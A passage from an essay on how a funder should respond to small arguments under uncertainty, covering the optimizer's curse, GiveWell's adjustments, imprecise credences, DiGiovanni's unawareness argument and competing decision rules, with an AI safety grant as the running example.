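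The foundation may have found its programme by picking the highest of several estimates. Suppose it reviewed ten proposals whose true values follow its prior, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 5, and its analysts estimated each value with an error whose standard deviation was 15. The highest of the ten estimates would average about 28, but the programme with that estimate would be worth only about 6.4 on average. So an estimate of 30 is roughly what the foundation should expect for the top proposal of ten, even if that proposal is not exceptional.

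Shrinkage, the remedy Smith and Winkler propose, corrects for this automatically. The formula turns an estimate of 28 into 6.4, which is what the winning programme is worth on average, so the staff needn't make a further deduction for having picked the winner. Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the ten proposals, because all the estimates are equally reliable. It changes the decision when the staff are comparing estimates that differ in reliability, or comparing a shaky estimate with a fallback whose value is secure.

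Specialists make the mistake too. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the past decade of *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler's article. All but two evaluated their recommended policies with a method that this bias is known to affect. Avoiding spreadsheets doesn't prevent the bias either because, as Coverage Critic (2019) points out, a donor who compares charities by how promising they feel is still picking the highest of several uncertain, possibly biased judgments.

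### Where the prior comes from

The obvious objection is that the foundation's answer depends on a made-up prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 10 instead of 5, the same estimate of 30 would give 12.0, and the programme would easily come out ahead. With a standard deviation of 2, it would give 4.5.

Karnofsky concedes much of this. He asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, from health charities or from charities in general, and notes that nobody has the averages for these groups. In a comment on GiveWell's post, David Barry showed how much the assumed spread matters. He supposed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 is in the top 5%. A typical charity then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

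Funders with many estimates can try to work out the prior from those estimates. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis is based on this idea, and according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), both Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later used it. The variance of a set of estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. If the foundation's estimates for past programmes have a variance of 250 and the errors account for 225, the true values have a variance of 25, which gives the standard deviation of 5. Because 25 is a small difference between two large numbers, it is sensitive to the assumed error. If the typical error is 14 instead of 15, the true variance is 54, and the estimate of 30 leads to a posterior mean of 9.6, which changes the decision.

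Even this method has little data to use in AI safety. Funders can count papers and trained researchers, but no one has measured how far any past grant changed the probability of catastrophe.

The best reply is that a funder who leaves out the prior is still choosing one. Taking the 30 literally amounts to using a prior with unlimited spread, on which a programme worth a million units is as likely beforehand as one worth 4, and no funder believes that. Karnofsky's own solution is to use an intuitive prior and say openly that it is an intuition, though he admits that gut feeling can be an excuse for believing what one likes. Amodei thought the formula was better at showing that a raw estimate is misleading than at producing a precise replacement. A foundation could reasonably use it to find out which priors would justify the grant, and then argue about those priors.

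### Heavy tails and growing errors

A normal prior makes extreme successes almost impossible. Under the foundation's prior, the chance that a programme is truly worth 40 or more is less than one in a trillion, so any estimate that high must be mostly error. Ord objected that cost-effectiveness follows neither a normal distribution nor the log-normal one that Karnofsky also allowed, in which the logarithm of the value is normal. Some health programmes do harm, which a log-normal distribution rules out, and others save so much money that their cost-effectiveness has no upper limit.

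A heavy-tailed distribution gives more probability to extreme values. Suppose the foundation thinks that 5% of programmes belong to an exceptional group, whose values also average 4 but have a standard deviation of 50, so that some do enormous good and others enormous harm. An estimate of 30 then gives a posterior mean of 7.7, compared with 6.6 under the normal prior. An estimate of 45 gives 16.6 instead of 8.1, because the probability that the programme is exceptional has risen from 5% to 25%. The colleague's correction therefore raises the posterior mean by almost 9 units, rather than 1.5.

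Errors can also have heavy tails. An analyst may misplace a decimal point or forget a whole class of costs, so a very high estimate is some evidence of a blunder. If we keep the original normal prior but assume that 5% of the time the analyst's error has a standard deviation of 150, the estimate of 45 is adjusted to 7.6, and the programme again falls behind the fallback. A funder impressed by a very high estimate should therefore ask whether extraordinary programmes or serious mistakes are more common in its field. Karnofsky, replying to Ord, said that he found the log-normal assumption reasonable even for extinction risks and that most of his argument didn't depend on it. That is true of the direction of the adjustment, since all of these versions lower a high estimate, but whether a funder should make the grant can depend on the size of the adjustment.

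An estimate's error often grows with the size of the effect. The correction to the number of researchers left the error at 15. Suppose the colleague instead shows that the stakes are 50% higher. This multiplies everything in the analyst's model, so the estimate rises to 45 and the error to 22.5. With the same prior, the weight on the estimate drops from 10% to under 5%, and the posterior mean falls from 6.6 to 5.9, so the grant looks worse even though the work now appears more important.

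Whether that is reasonable depends on where the prior came from. If it rests on what philanthropy in general achieves, a bigger claim with a bigger error deserves more suspicion. But if it rests on earlier AI safety grants, higher stakes mean those grants were worth 50% more too. The prior mean then becomes 6, with a standard deviation of 7.5, and the posterior mean rises to 9.9. The foundation should decide what its prior rests on before it hears the argument, when it is less tempted to choose the prior that suits it.

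### How GiveWell adjusts its estimates

*How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (GiveWell, December 2023) explains that GiveWell's researchers now adjust the separate inputs to a model, rather than relying on overall intuition, and then rank programmes by the resulting best guesses. For example, one trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result and the treatment had much smaller effects on other outcomes, such as years of schooling. It barely adjusts the results for drugs that prevent seasonal malaria, because several good trials agree.

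The researchers don't specify a prior distribution or use the formula, but if the prior mean is zero, counting 13% of a result implies that the error's standard deviation is about 2.6 times the prior's. GiveWell prefers to adjust inputs because people have better intuitions about how much deworming could plausibly raise incomes than about how cost-effective a charity could be.

This can still go wrong when staff forget to adjust an input. GiveWell found that it had taken noisy tests of insecticide resistance at face value. Based on those tests, it had cut the estimated value of bednets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It suspected that most of the difference was noise and that it might be sending too little money to Chad.

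Noah Haber, who won a GiveWell prize for criticising its methods, proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of estimated cost-effectiveness. GiveWell declined, saying this would penalise uncertainty twice. In the running case, the posterior mean of 6.6 already reflects the doubts about the analyst's model. Ranking by the 20th percentile of the same posterior, about 2.6, would add risk aversion. A funder might be risk-averse for other reasons, but the optimizer's curse does not require it.

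GiveWell's work on vitamin A supplements is an example of such adjustments after years of research. According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 27* (2026), trials found that the supplements cut deaths among young children by 19% on average. GiveWell now expects a reduction of between 1% and 11% in the places it models, with a median of 4%. Its estimate is lower partly because measles kills fewer children than in the 1980s and 1990s, when most of the trials took place, and vitamin A deficiency is probably rarer. Children in the trials also received a dose every five months on average, compared with every six months in current programmes, and adjusting for that difference alone lowered the estimate by 17%. These adjustments correct for known differences between the trials and the present. Shrinking a noisy result towards a prior is a separate adjustment, though both usually lower the estimate.

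GiveWell also considered an argument that it didn't fully accept. Two researchers found statistical signs that disappointing vitamin A trials had gone unpublished, and their correction would have halved the estimated effect. GiveWell restricted its analysis to the 11 trials large enough to measure deaths and asked two veterans of the field whether they knew of any unpublished trials of that kind. Neither did, and GiveWell now makes no deduction for publication bias. It estimates that its most recent published grant for the supplements, in 2025, is still 25 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, partly because it now chooses locations more carefully.

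Nobody can observe the true value of these programmes, and GiveWell says it may be adjusting too much or too little. Its first reviews of past grants offer a partial check. GiveWell estimates that a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which encourages vaccination, averted 7,900 deaths, up from the 4,300 it had predicted. For part of a vitamin A grant, it now estimates 450 deaths averted, down from 2,200. An uncorrected optimizer's curse would tend to make results worse than predicted. These two mixed results don't clearly show whether GiveWell adjusts too much or too little, and both revised figures are themselves GiveWell's estimates.

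Other funders make similar adjustments. Founders Pledge's *Replicability and Generalisability* applies separate discounts for the chance that a trial wouldn't replicate and the chance that its result wouldn't hold elsewhere. Coefficient Giving compared samples of grants with GiveWell in 2022 and found that GiveWell made more explicit downward adjustments but also counted more secondary benefits, such as higher incomes from health programmes. A funder that combined only the discounts from one organisation with only the benefits from the other would get figures that neither would accept.

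### Why two funders should move by different amounts

Two funders who agree on a programme's expected value can still be right to respond differently to the same evidence, because one's estimate may be more resilient, or harder to move, than the other's.

After updating on the analyst's first estimate, the foundation has a posterior mean of 6.6 and a standard deviation of about 4.7. Suppose another funder, which has supported the same programme for years, also has a mean of 6.6 but a standard deviation of 1. Both would choose the fallback. An independent evaluation, with an error of 5, then puts the programme's value at 16.6. The foundation's mean rises to 11.3, so it funds the programme. The other funder's mean rises only to 7.0, so it doesn't. Both have followed the formula correctly, so neither has grounds to call the other stubborn or gullible.

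Even before the evaluation arrives, the foundation can expect its mean to shift by about 3.3 units (one standard deviation), while the other funder can expect a shift of only 0.2. Neither can predict the direction of its shift, since a funder that expected to move up should have moved already.

Even a resilient estimate should move when an argument identifies a benefit it left out. If both funders had overlooked the free software, and its 3 units are certain, both should raise their estimates from 6.6 to 9.6. The experienced funder's long record is strong evidence about the things it has tracked, but it doesn't cover a benefit the funder never counted.

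On the standard view, resilience affects how a funder learns but not what it should choose today, because expected value already accounts for the uncertainty. But GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* compares two cases with the same 50% probability and argues that a person should be more hesitant to act when the reasoning behind it is less well understood. If the 50% includes every doubt about the reasoning, it is hard to see why a single, final choice should differ. In practice people rarely include every doubt, so their hesitation may reflect something they left out of the estimate.

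### One grant or a divided budget

The importance of a small change in the estimate also depends on the kind of decision. With a yes-or-no grant, the foundation funds the programme if its expected value is above 8. Moving the estimate from 6.6 to 7.6, or from 17 to 12, doesn't change the decision. Moving it from 6.6 to 8.1 redirects the whole $1 million, but the foundation gains only 0.1 units because the two options are almost equally good. In general, a funder that ignores an argument can't lose more units than the argument should have moved its estimate.

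Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, describes the same pattern in the vitamin A work. He said that new research probably changes little for programmes that are clearly worth funding or clearly not, but matters for those near the funding threshold. A funder with a large portfolio will usually have some programmes near the threshold. If it is considering 100 grants with expected values spread evenly from 0 to 16, an argument that adds one unit to each will move about six of them above the threshold.

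Dividing a budget is different when returns diminish, meaning that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. A common assumption is that value grows with the logarithm of spending. If the foundation gives a share p of its budget to the programme and the rest to the fallback, the total value, apart from a constant, is

a × ln(p) + b × ln(1 − p)

The weights a and b stand for how much good the next dollar would do in each place if both had received the same amount. The best split is the one where moving a dollar from one to the other gains nothing, so a/p = b/(1 − p), which gives

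p = a / (a + b)

If the programme has a weight of 10 and the alternative has a weight of 8, the programme gets 10/18 of the money, or 56%. If an argument lowers the programme's weight to 7, it gets 7/15, or 47%. That is a drop of 9 percentage points, whereas in a yes-or-no choice the same argument would have removed all of the programme's funding. Even a slight change in a weight moves some money, but the gain from a small adjustment is small because, near the best split, the last dollar does about equally well on either side.

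Coefficient Giving's comparison with GiveWell is a real case of checking whether the last dollars spent on two options do equal good. After revising how it converts GiveWell's units into its own, Coefficient Giving concluded that GiveWell's recommendations looked 44% more favourable than before, and that the last grants the two organisations fund are probably about equally good. In the example, raising the fallback's weight by 44%, from 8 to 11.5, would cut the programme's share from 56% to 46%.

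The exact shares depend on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of spending. If value grows with the square root of spending, returns diminish more slowly and the best split is proportional to the squares of the weights, so the programme's share goes from 61% to 43%. The logarithm also makes the first dollar to any cause infinitely valuable, so every cause with a positive weight gets a share. If an argument pushes the programme's expected value below zero, the formula no longer applies and the programme should get nothing.

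Diminishing returns depend on everyone's spending. Suppose other donors already give $100 million to each cause and the foundation has $10 million to add. With weights of 10 and 8, the best division of the $210 million gives the programme's cause $117 million, so the foundation should put its whole $10 million there. With weights of 7 and 8, the best division gives that cause $98 million, which is less than it already has, so the foundation should give everything to the fallback. Even when returns diminish, a small donor faces something close to a yes-or-no choice, and only a funder large enough to change the returns itself has reason to adjust its split with every argument.

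## When the estimate is a range, a small argument may settle nothing

A foundation that can't name one best estimate has no posterior mean to update. Its estimate of the programme's value is the whole range from -10 to +30 units, and each figure in that range comes from a probability distribution. To choose between the programme and the fallback, it needs a rule for comparing options across a set of distributions, such as maximality, which Mogensen and DiGiovanni both use.

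Write P for the set, and EVₚ(A) for the expected value of option A on one distribution p. Then

A is better than B if and only if EVₚ(A) − EVₚ(B) > 0 for every p in P

The fallback is worth 8 on every distribution, so the programme's advantage over it runs from -18 to +22, and the two are incomparable.

| Effect of the argument | Programme | Programme minus fallback | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | -10 to +30 | -18 to +22 | Incomparable |
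| 3 units more | -7 to +33 | -15 to +25 | Incomparable |
| 3 units less | -13 to +27 | -21 to +19 | Incomparable |
| 19 units more | +9 to +49 | +1 to +41 | Programme better |
| 23 units less | -33 to +7 | -41 to -1 | Fallback better |

The programme's estimated value ranges from −10 to 30 units, with a midpoint of 10, and the fallback is worth 8. An argument settles which is better only if it moves the whole range to one side of 8. That takes a rise of more than 18 units, which brings the bottom of the range above 8, or a fall of more than 22, which brings the top below it.

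An argument that narrows the range can also fail to settle the choice. If the colleague shows that the programme can't do harm, the range becomes 0 to +30 and the programme's advantage over the fallback becomes -8 to +22, which still includes zero. To favour the programme, the staff would have to learn that it is worth more than 8, which is much harder than learning that it is harmless. DiGiovanni makes a related point in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. Although the fallback is better than keeping the money under every distribution and the programme is not, it doesn't follow that the fallback is better than the programme.

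Small arguments matter much more when two options share the same doubts. Suppose the foundation is choosing between the programme with and without the free software, which is worth 3 units to hospitals. The ranges, -7 to +33 with the software and -10 to +30 without it, overlap almost completely. But the version with the software is better, because it is worth exactly 3 units more on every distribution. An analyst who subtracted the ends of one range from the opposite ends of the other would get -37 to +43 and wrongly call the two versions incomparable. The staff have to take the difference on each distribution before looking at the range of those differences. Two grants for similar safety research may be close to this situation, so an argument too small to decide between AI safety and health could still decide between those grants.

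When two options are incomparable, the maximality rule permits either. The foundation may fund the programme because of a promise it made, or because its founders care about the subject, but it can't say that it chose the programme because it would do more good.

### Why a small improvement may not break the deadlock

In 2025 DiGiovanni gave an example of insensitivity to mild sweetening. Someone is deciding whether to work on AI control, meaning methods that keep an AI system from doing damage even if it has harmful aims. She has considered how this work could help and how it could backfire, and has no idea which matters more. Then she hears that AI control might also slightly harm digital minds, AI systems whose welfare may matter in its own right. DiGiovanni thinks it would be odd for her to conclude that the work is therefore slightly bad, since she still has no idea how the larger benefits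 and harms compare.

The odd conclusion would be correct if she had started from a tie, but her options are incomparable, like the foundation's.

Another of DiGiovanni's examples is an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which nearly 34,000 people have signed. Suppose you give their opinion a little weight but can't say whether a pause would make catastrophe more or less likely. If the count then reaches 40,000, the new signatures are slight evidence in favour of a pause, but DiGiovanni thinks you should still have no view. Michael Dickens, replying in 2026, does not share this intuition. He thinks his credence should move if the count grew faster than he expected. He admits that he might waver as much at 40,000 signatures as at 34,000, but says this is because thinking about the question again moves his credence more than 6,000 signatures do.

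That is the fragile but precise credence that Lewis describes, and from outside it looks much like having a range. But when Dickens has to stop thinking and decide, he acts on whatever his credence is at that moment, so a small argument can change his decision. On DiGiovanni's account, there is no single number for the argument to shift. A range of -10 to +30 means that the programme is better than a certain -11, worse than a certain +31, and incomparable with any certain amount in between. It doesn't mean that the staff would settle on some figure inside the range if they thought for longer, or that they find all the figures equally plausible.

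DiGiovanni presents these examples as consequences of having a range and doesn't claim they show that anyone should have one. So the foundation can set aside the colleague's 3 units only if it has independent reason to think its evidence leaves such a wide range.

### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni argues from unawareness, which means failing to conceive of some relevant possibilities or conceiving of them only coarsely. He made the case in a series of essays in 2025 and restated it in June 2026 in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. His argument concerns impartial altruists, people who want to do the most good for everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. He concludes that concern for the impartial good gives them no justified preference for any action over any other. Other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion,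 still apply.

The argument has a normative premise, a conceptual premise and an empirical premise. Under the normative premise, to prefer A to B on impartial grounds, you have to expect that an idealised version of yourself, with your evidence but able to add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value. DiGiovanni's use of "expect" includes rough, informal weighing and doesn't require certainty. But a rule of thumb that favours A is not enough unless you have a reason to think the rule tends to match what your idealised self would conclude.

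The conceptual premise is that if your understanding of the consequences of two actions, A and B, is coarse enough, you have no argument for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or the same. You can't defend a precise expected value, because you have no reason to prefer that number to nearby ones, and you can't defend a vaguer best guess that A is better. The empirical premise is that our understanding is this coarse for any pair of actions.

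Ordinary uncertainty doesn't have this effect. Suppose B saves two more lives than A in one scenario, and A saves one more life than B in another that is three times as likely. A is then better in expectation. But this calculation requires each scenario to have a definite value. "AI systems with the wrong goals take over" covers a huge number of futures, some far worse than others, since some of those systems might be spiteful and others merely indifferent. Finer categories only partly solve this. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce 1,024 categories, each of which needs its own probability and value and still contains a great many futures.

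A model can put all the possibilities nobody has thought of into a catch-all category, but the funder still has to decide what that category is worth. DiGiovanni argues that the considerations people have found so far are not a fair sample of all the considerations there are, which makes them a less useful guide to the rest. People notice ideas that interest them and pick up others from friends or from what they happen to read. The resulting bias could make an estimate too optimistic or too pessimistic, and nobody knows by how much.

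This makes it hard to learn from a new discovery. In one of his examples, an advocate for the welfare of digital minds realises that her campaign might make people more sympathetic to AI systems that are trying to seize power. That counts against the campaign, but it may also be evidence about the considerations she hasn't found yet. To apply Bayes' rule to them, she would need to know how likely she was to find this worry given each possible set of undiscovered considerations, and she has no basis for those probabilities.

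DiGiovanni also infers from history that we have probably missed considerations that would reverse our own conclusions. Faster technological progress has generally been good for people, but it may now do harm if it mainly speeds up AI and leaves less time to make AI safe. Telling people that farm animals are intelligent may lead some of them to eat a larger number of smaller animals instead. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. He might have spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never considered the benefits of science. The inference is reasonable as far as it goes, but DiGiovanni picked these cases because an intervention's apparent value reversed or came into doubt, so they don't show how often that happens. None of them establishes that an intervention did more harm than good.

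The foundation can end up with a wide range even if it knows each effect fairly well. Suppose the programme does between 100 and 120 units of good through some channels and between 90 and 110 units of harm through others, and the two totals can vary independently. The staff know each total to within about 10%, but the net value still ranges from -10 to +30, because the totals mostly cancel while their uncertainties add up.

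The fallback's value is also a range, because the figure of 8 leaves out a health charity's long-run effects. If those effects could add or subtract 15 units, independently of anything that affects the programme, the programme's advantage would run from -33 to +37. The colleague would then need an argument worth more than 33 units to make the programme better across the whole range.

### Disputes about the evidence

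Some critics accept DiGiovanni's standard, at least for the sake of argument, and say that people can meet it. Lewis thinks, based on his forecasting record, that our guesses about which actions do more good are better than chance. He has predicted elections, legislation and property prices while knowing very little about any of them. His Brier score, which measures the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, is about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Lower is better, and on the scale Lewis appears to use, answering 50% to everything would score 0.5. The outcomes he predicts have many tangled causes, as the long-run effects of an action do, so he sees no reason why judgment should beat chance on the former and fail completely on the latter.

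DiGiovanni accepts the forecasting record but doubts that it applies to AI safety grants. How long a war lasts depends on social forces that people understand fairly well, whereas the effect of a safety grant may depend on how a new kind of intelligence behaves. The funder also has to compare two very small probabilities, that the grant prevents a catastrophe and that it causes one. DiGiovanni adds that the estimates of AI risk by superforecasters, people with the best forecasting records, still differ by several orders of magnitude after long debate. This disagreement is weaker evidence for his view than it may seem, because people can disagree enormously about the size of a risk and still agree on which actions would reduce it.

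Dickens answers that nobody has direct evidence that superforecasters are accurate about 2027 either, yet everyone expects their past success to continue. He places dice, geopolitics and the far future on a single scale of predictability, and sees no point where forecasting becomes impossible. DiGiovanni claims that the evidence leaves a much wider range for the far future, wide enough to include zero. He has since said that he doesn't claim a difference in kind.

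Suppose the foundation's staff do better than chance, judging correctly 55% of the time whether a safety grant helps, and a grant does M units of good when they are right and M units of harm when they are wrong. The expected value of following their judgment is 0.55M − 0.45M = 0.1M, so the foundation should follow it. DiGiovanni objects that nothing justifies choosing exactly 55%. If the evidence is consistent with anything from 40% to 70%, the expected value runs from −0.2M to +0.4M.

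Research could narrow that range. DiGiovanni suggests comparing forecasting methods across fields where people have discovered game-changing considerations at different rates, to see which methods stay accurate when such discoveries are common. Until someone does this, Lewis has some evidence that judgment works on hard questions, but DiGiovanni has reasons to doubt that it works on this one.

Greaves and MacAskill dispute the range. In 2021 they wrote that no reasonable set of probability distributions includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100, which would be ten lives for the foundation's $1 million. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how badly such work could backfire, citing the parameter ranges that produced negative totals in his four-outcome model. Both sides have little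 data and are reporting judgments about what is reasonable.

Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right, a lower bound of 0.001 lives saved per $100 wouldn't decide the foundation's grant. By GiveWell's 2018 figures, $100 spent on bednets did as much good as preventing between 0.03 and 0.13 child deaths. A programme that was certain to meet the lower bound would do some good, but it might do much less than the nets.

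Another objection is that unawareness would undermine everyday choices too. You may have overlooked some way the sandwich in front of you could be deadly, yet you eat it. DiGiovanni says you can dismiss this possibility because you understand food and digestion well enough and have a long record of harmless meals. Impartial altruists have neither advantage when they try to steer the far future. His test is whether the comparison changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details.

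Dickens isn't satisfied, because he has never eaten this particular sandwich and so also has to assume that his past meals are relevant. Since unawareness concerns what lies outside a person's model, nobody can show that the chance of an outcome they never considered is below, say, 5%. He thinks that if people may make such assumptions without proof when they choose lunch, they may also do so when they give money away.

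DiGiovanni has the better of this exchange, I'd be tempted to say, only on the narrow point that a difference of degree can matter.

 

Widening the range of an estimate can be enough by itself to make two options incomparable, but nobody can say how wide the range must be. A reader asked DiGiovanni to compare a minute of torture with a minute of listening to music. DiGiovanni was very confident that the music was better if only effects within that minute counted. He thought the two would become incomparable at some point as effects were counted over a longer period, but that working out when was intractable in practice. So the argument doesn't affect estimates of how a bednet changes child deaths over the next few years, but it is little help to a foundation assessing policy work that should produce results within a decade.

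### Disputes about what counts as justification

The claim that unknown effects cancel out begins as a claim about evidence, which takes Greaves's answer to simple cluelessness and applies it to considerations nobody has discovered yet. DiGiovanni replies that discovering one consideration gives you evidence about those you haven't found, and that the evidence in each direction is unlikely to balance exactly.

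A funder with precise credences can accept all of that. It stops assuming that the unknown effects sum to zero, judges how much it can learn from the discovery, and arrives at a different number. The dispute is then whether the funder is justified in using that number, and more facts about AI safety may not resolve it.

Dickens illustrates his side with two hidden piles of heavy objects. He can think of weak reasons why either pile might be heavier, so he expects those reasons to balance. If he then learns that a pebble came out of the left pile, he leans slightly towards the left pile being heavier, because an object drawn at random is more likely to come from the larger pile. One commenter objected that the pebble is strong evidence compared with the earlier reasons, and proposed a light wind that blows dust from one pile to the other. Anyone who bets on a pile because of the dust is treating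 all the earlier reasons as balanced to within a few specks. The colleague's 3 units are like the dust, since they add a little weight to one side and are not evidence about the rest.

Dickens also argues that people can have good reasons without being able to state them, as when mathematicians sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. DiGiovanni answers that he is asking for more justification for one verdict than for the other, not for a formal proof, and that an intuition is one more item to weigh. The comparison with mathematics has a further weakness, because mathematicians eventually find out whether many of their hunches were right, whereas a funder never learns what a grant did to the long-run future.

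Other critics argue that the foundation has to do something with its $1 million, so it might as well treat its best guess as a ranking. DiGiovanni agrees that it must choose but denies that this gives it a reason to prefer either option. Lewis adds that people make better decisions in practice when they use precise numbers. According to DiGiovanni's restatement, this argument is circular, because averaging a method's past results and applying that average to a new decision already requires a precise view of which past cases are relevant. That seems to dismiss Lewis's point too quickly where results can be observed. If funders who wrote down precise estimates did better on grants with measurable outcomes, this would be some evidence for the habit, though it wouldn't show that the habit works for outcomes nobody can measure.

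Some people find the conclusion so implausible that they would sooner reject a premise, and it is extreme. When a reader asked whether torturing his family and friends or giving $100 to a shrimp-welfare charity would do more for expected impartial welfare, DiGiovanni confirmed that on his view the answer is indeterminate. He added that other moral norms plainly forbid the torture. He thinks nobody can judge by intuition which of two actions has better total consequences, because the consequences are too complicated to add up that way.

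*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that hard questions are easy to find, but that full cluelessness is a much stronger claim and it is premature to treat it as settled. A fallibilist acts on her best judgment and accepts that it may be wrong. DiGiovanni can reply that his claim concerns what present evidence supports, and that it leaves room for inquiry. Still, a funder who is unsure of his premises should be unsure of his conclusion, and each premise is open to serious doubt. He says himself that he feels relatively confused about the normative premise and about the case against best guesses. (The philosophers Adam Elga and Caspar Hare raise separate objections, which concern series of bets and deference to a better-informed view.)

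The two kinds of dispute call for different responses from the foundation. Better evidence about how safety grants backfire could narrow its range until the programme and the fallback become comparable. But the staff have to decide for themselves whether they may act on a best guess while the range is still wide, because such evidence can't settle that question. Their decision determines whether the colleague's 3 units can change the grant.

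### The critiques competition

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a competition for critiques of the unawareness argument. Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself judged the 76 entries. They gave $2,500 to the winner and $1,500 to each of two runners-up, but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, which remains open. They saw some promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds.

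This is weak evidence that the argument is sound. One judge wrote it, another contributed key points to it, and Mogensen had already defended a similar conclusion about charities. The judges also knew who had written most of the entries. Magnus Vinding, a runner-up, used a pseudonym because he had dealt with all three judges before and thought blind review would be fairer. The organiser admitted that he hadn't thought of this when he designed the competition. A panel that included convinced defenders of precise credences would have been a better test.

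The judges' comments are more informative than their verdict. The three prize-winning essays were about what a person may do when the range is wide, and none relied on showing that the evidence leaves a narrow one. Vinding's essay challenged maximality directly.

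## How different decision rules respond to the same argument

Maximality is only one of the rules a foundation could use to make a choice when it has a set of probability distributions. Suppose its staff accept the argument that the programme is worth 3 units less, which lowers the programme's range to between -13 and +27. Under some rules the foundation's choice stays the same, while under others it redirects the whole $1 million. The last column of the table shows the results if a different argument instead narrows the range to between 9 and 20.

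| Rule | -10 to +30 | -13 to +27 | 9 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either | Either | Programme |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either | Programme |
| Maximin | Fallback (-10 against 8) | Fallback (-13 against 8) | Programme (9 against 8) |
| Midpoint | Programme (10 against 8) | Fallback (7 against 8) | Programme (14.5 against 8) |
| Minimax regret | Programme (18 against 22) | Fallback (21 against 19) | Programme (0 against 12) |

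Each bracket gives the programme's figure and then the fallback's. For regret, the lower figure wins.

The five rules give the same answer once the whole range is above 8. While the range includes 8, the effect of the argument depends on the rule, and the staff can't work out which rule to use by learning more about the programme.

### Best on at least one distribution

E-admissibility permits an option if it has or ties for the highest expected value on at least one probability distribution in the set. The rule is appealing because a funder who follows it can always point to a reasonable distribution on which its choice was the best available. It permits the same choices as maximality when there are two options, but the two rules can differ when there are three, because maximality compares options in pairs.

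Elliott Thornley, who won the 2026 critiques competition, used a case of this kind. Someone is so clueless about a claim X that her set of probability distributions includes some that give X a probability below 1% and others that give it a probability above 99%. She can bet on X, which saves 100 lives if X is true; bet against X, which saves 100 lives if X is false; or save one life for certain. Betting on X saves less than one life in expectation if X's probability is below 1%, and so does betting against X if its probability is above 99%. Since neither bet is better than the certain option on every distribution, maximality permits saving one life. Yet on every distribution, one of the bets saves at least 50 lives in expectation.

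Thornley then gives her a coin. If p is the probability of X, tossing the coin to choose between the bets saves

(0.5 × 100p) + (0.5 × 100(1 − p)) = 50

lives in expectation, whatever p is. The coin toss is better than the certain life on every distribution, so even maximality now rules the certain life out. This holds generally if there are finitely many options and the set includes every average of its members. Any option that is best on no distribution is then worse, on every distribution, than some mixture of the available options. An option that is uniquely best on some distribution can't lose to a mixture in this way.

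Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose an option that isn't best under any of the probability assignments being considered, and that an option is permissible if it is uniquely best under at least one of them. The staff could find a permissible option by writing down the probabilities they would give if forced to, and choosing whatever has the highest expected value on those.

With only the programme and the fallback available, this changes nothing, because each is best on some distributions. But suppose the foundation could also fund a campaign to pause AI development. The campaign is worth -10 where the programme is worth +30, and +30 where the programme is worth -10, and their values sum to 20 on every distribution. Tossing a coin to choose between the programme and the campaign is therefore worth 10 on every distribution, which rules out the fallback. Splitting the $1 million equally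 between them has the same effect if half the money does half the good or harm.

An argument with a small effect can change which options are permissible. If it lowers the value of both the programme and the campaign by 3 units, the mixture is worth only 7, and the fallback is permissible again.

*Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) includes the judges' comments on the winning essays. Clifton liked Thornley's argument but called being uniquely best on one distribution "a very thin form of support". Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one distribution and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He didn't want such support to override other moral considerations. Thornley replied that an option his rule forbids could still be permissible once those considerations count too.

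Clifton also doubts that anyone must prefer the coin toss, because once the coin has landed they will no longer prefer the resulting bet to the alternative. Splitting the money avoids this problem, but some grants are hard to divide.

It is also hard to identify the options that are not best under any of a funder's probability distributions. Thornley had argued that giving $5 to Make-A-Wish must be one of them, because no amount of reflection would make $5 look better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that $5 can fail to be better than both amounts without being worse than either, and Thornley conceded that his test doesn't work. He also accepted that he may have overstated how close his rule comes to ordinary expected value. His rule lets a funder use an optimistic distribution in March and a pessimistic one in April, whereas a funder with precise credences has to use the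 same distribution for every decision.

### Rules that use the ends of the range

Maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the set of distributions is highest. It guarantees the foundation at least 8 units in expectation, whichever of them is right. It also fits the behaviour of the many people who, given Ellsberg's urn, prefer to bet on red, the colour whose odds they know.

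The rule's weakness is that it ignores everything above the minimum. It would choose the fallback over a programme worth between 7.99 and a million units. It would also choose the fallback over the programme in the running case, even if new evidence raised that programme's best figure from 30 to 300. An argument has to improve the worst case to change the decision, so the colleague who can describe the most alarming plausible way for a grant to backfire effectively controls the decision.

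The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains. The chooser gives a fixed weight w to the best case and the remainder to the worst. Applied to ranges of expected value, the score is

w × highest + (1 − w) × lowest

Maximin is the special case where w is 0, and the midpoint rule is the case where w is 0.5. In the running example, the programme scores 40w − 10 before the argument, which is more than 8 if w is above 0.45. After the argument it scores 40w − 13, which is more than 8 only if w is above 0.525. The argument therefore changes the decision only for funders whose w is between 0.45 and 0.525, which includes those who use the midpoint rule.

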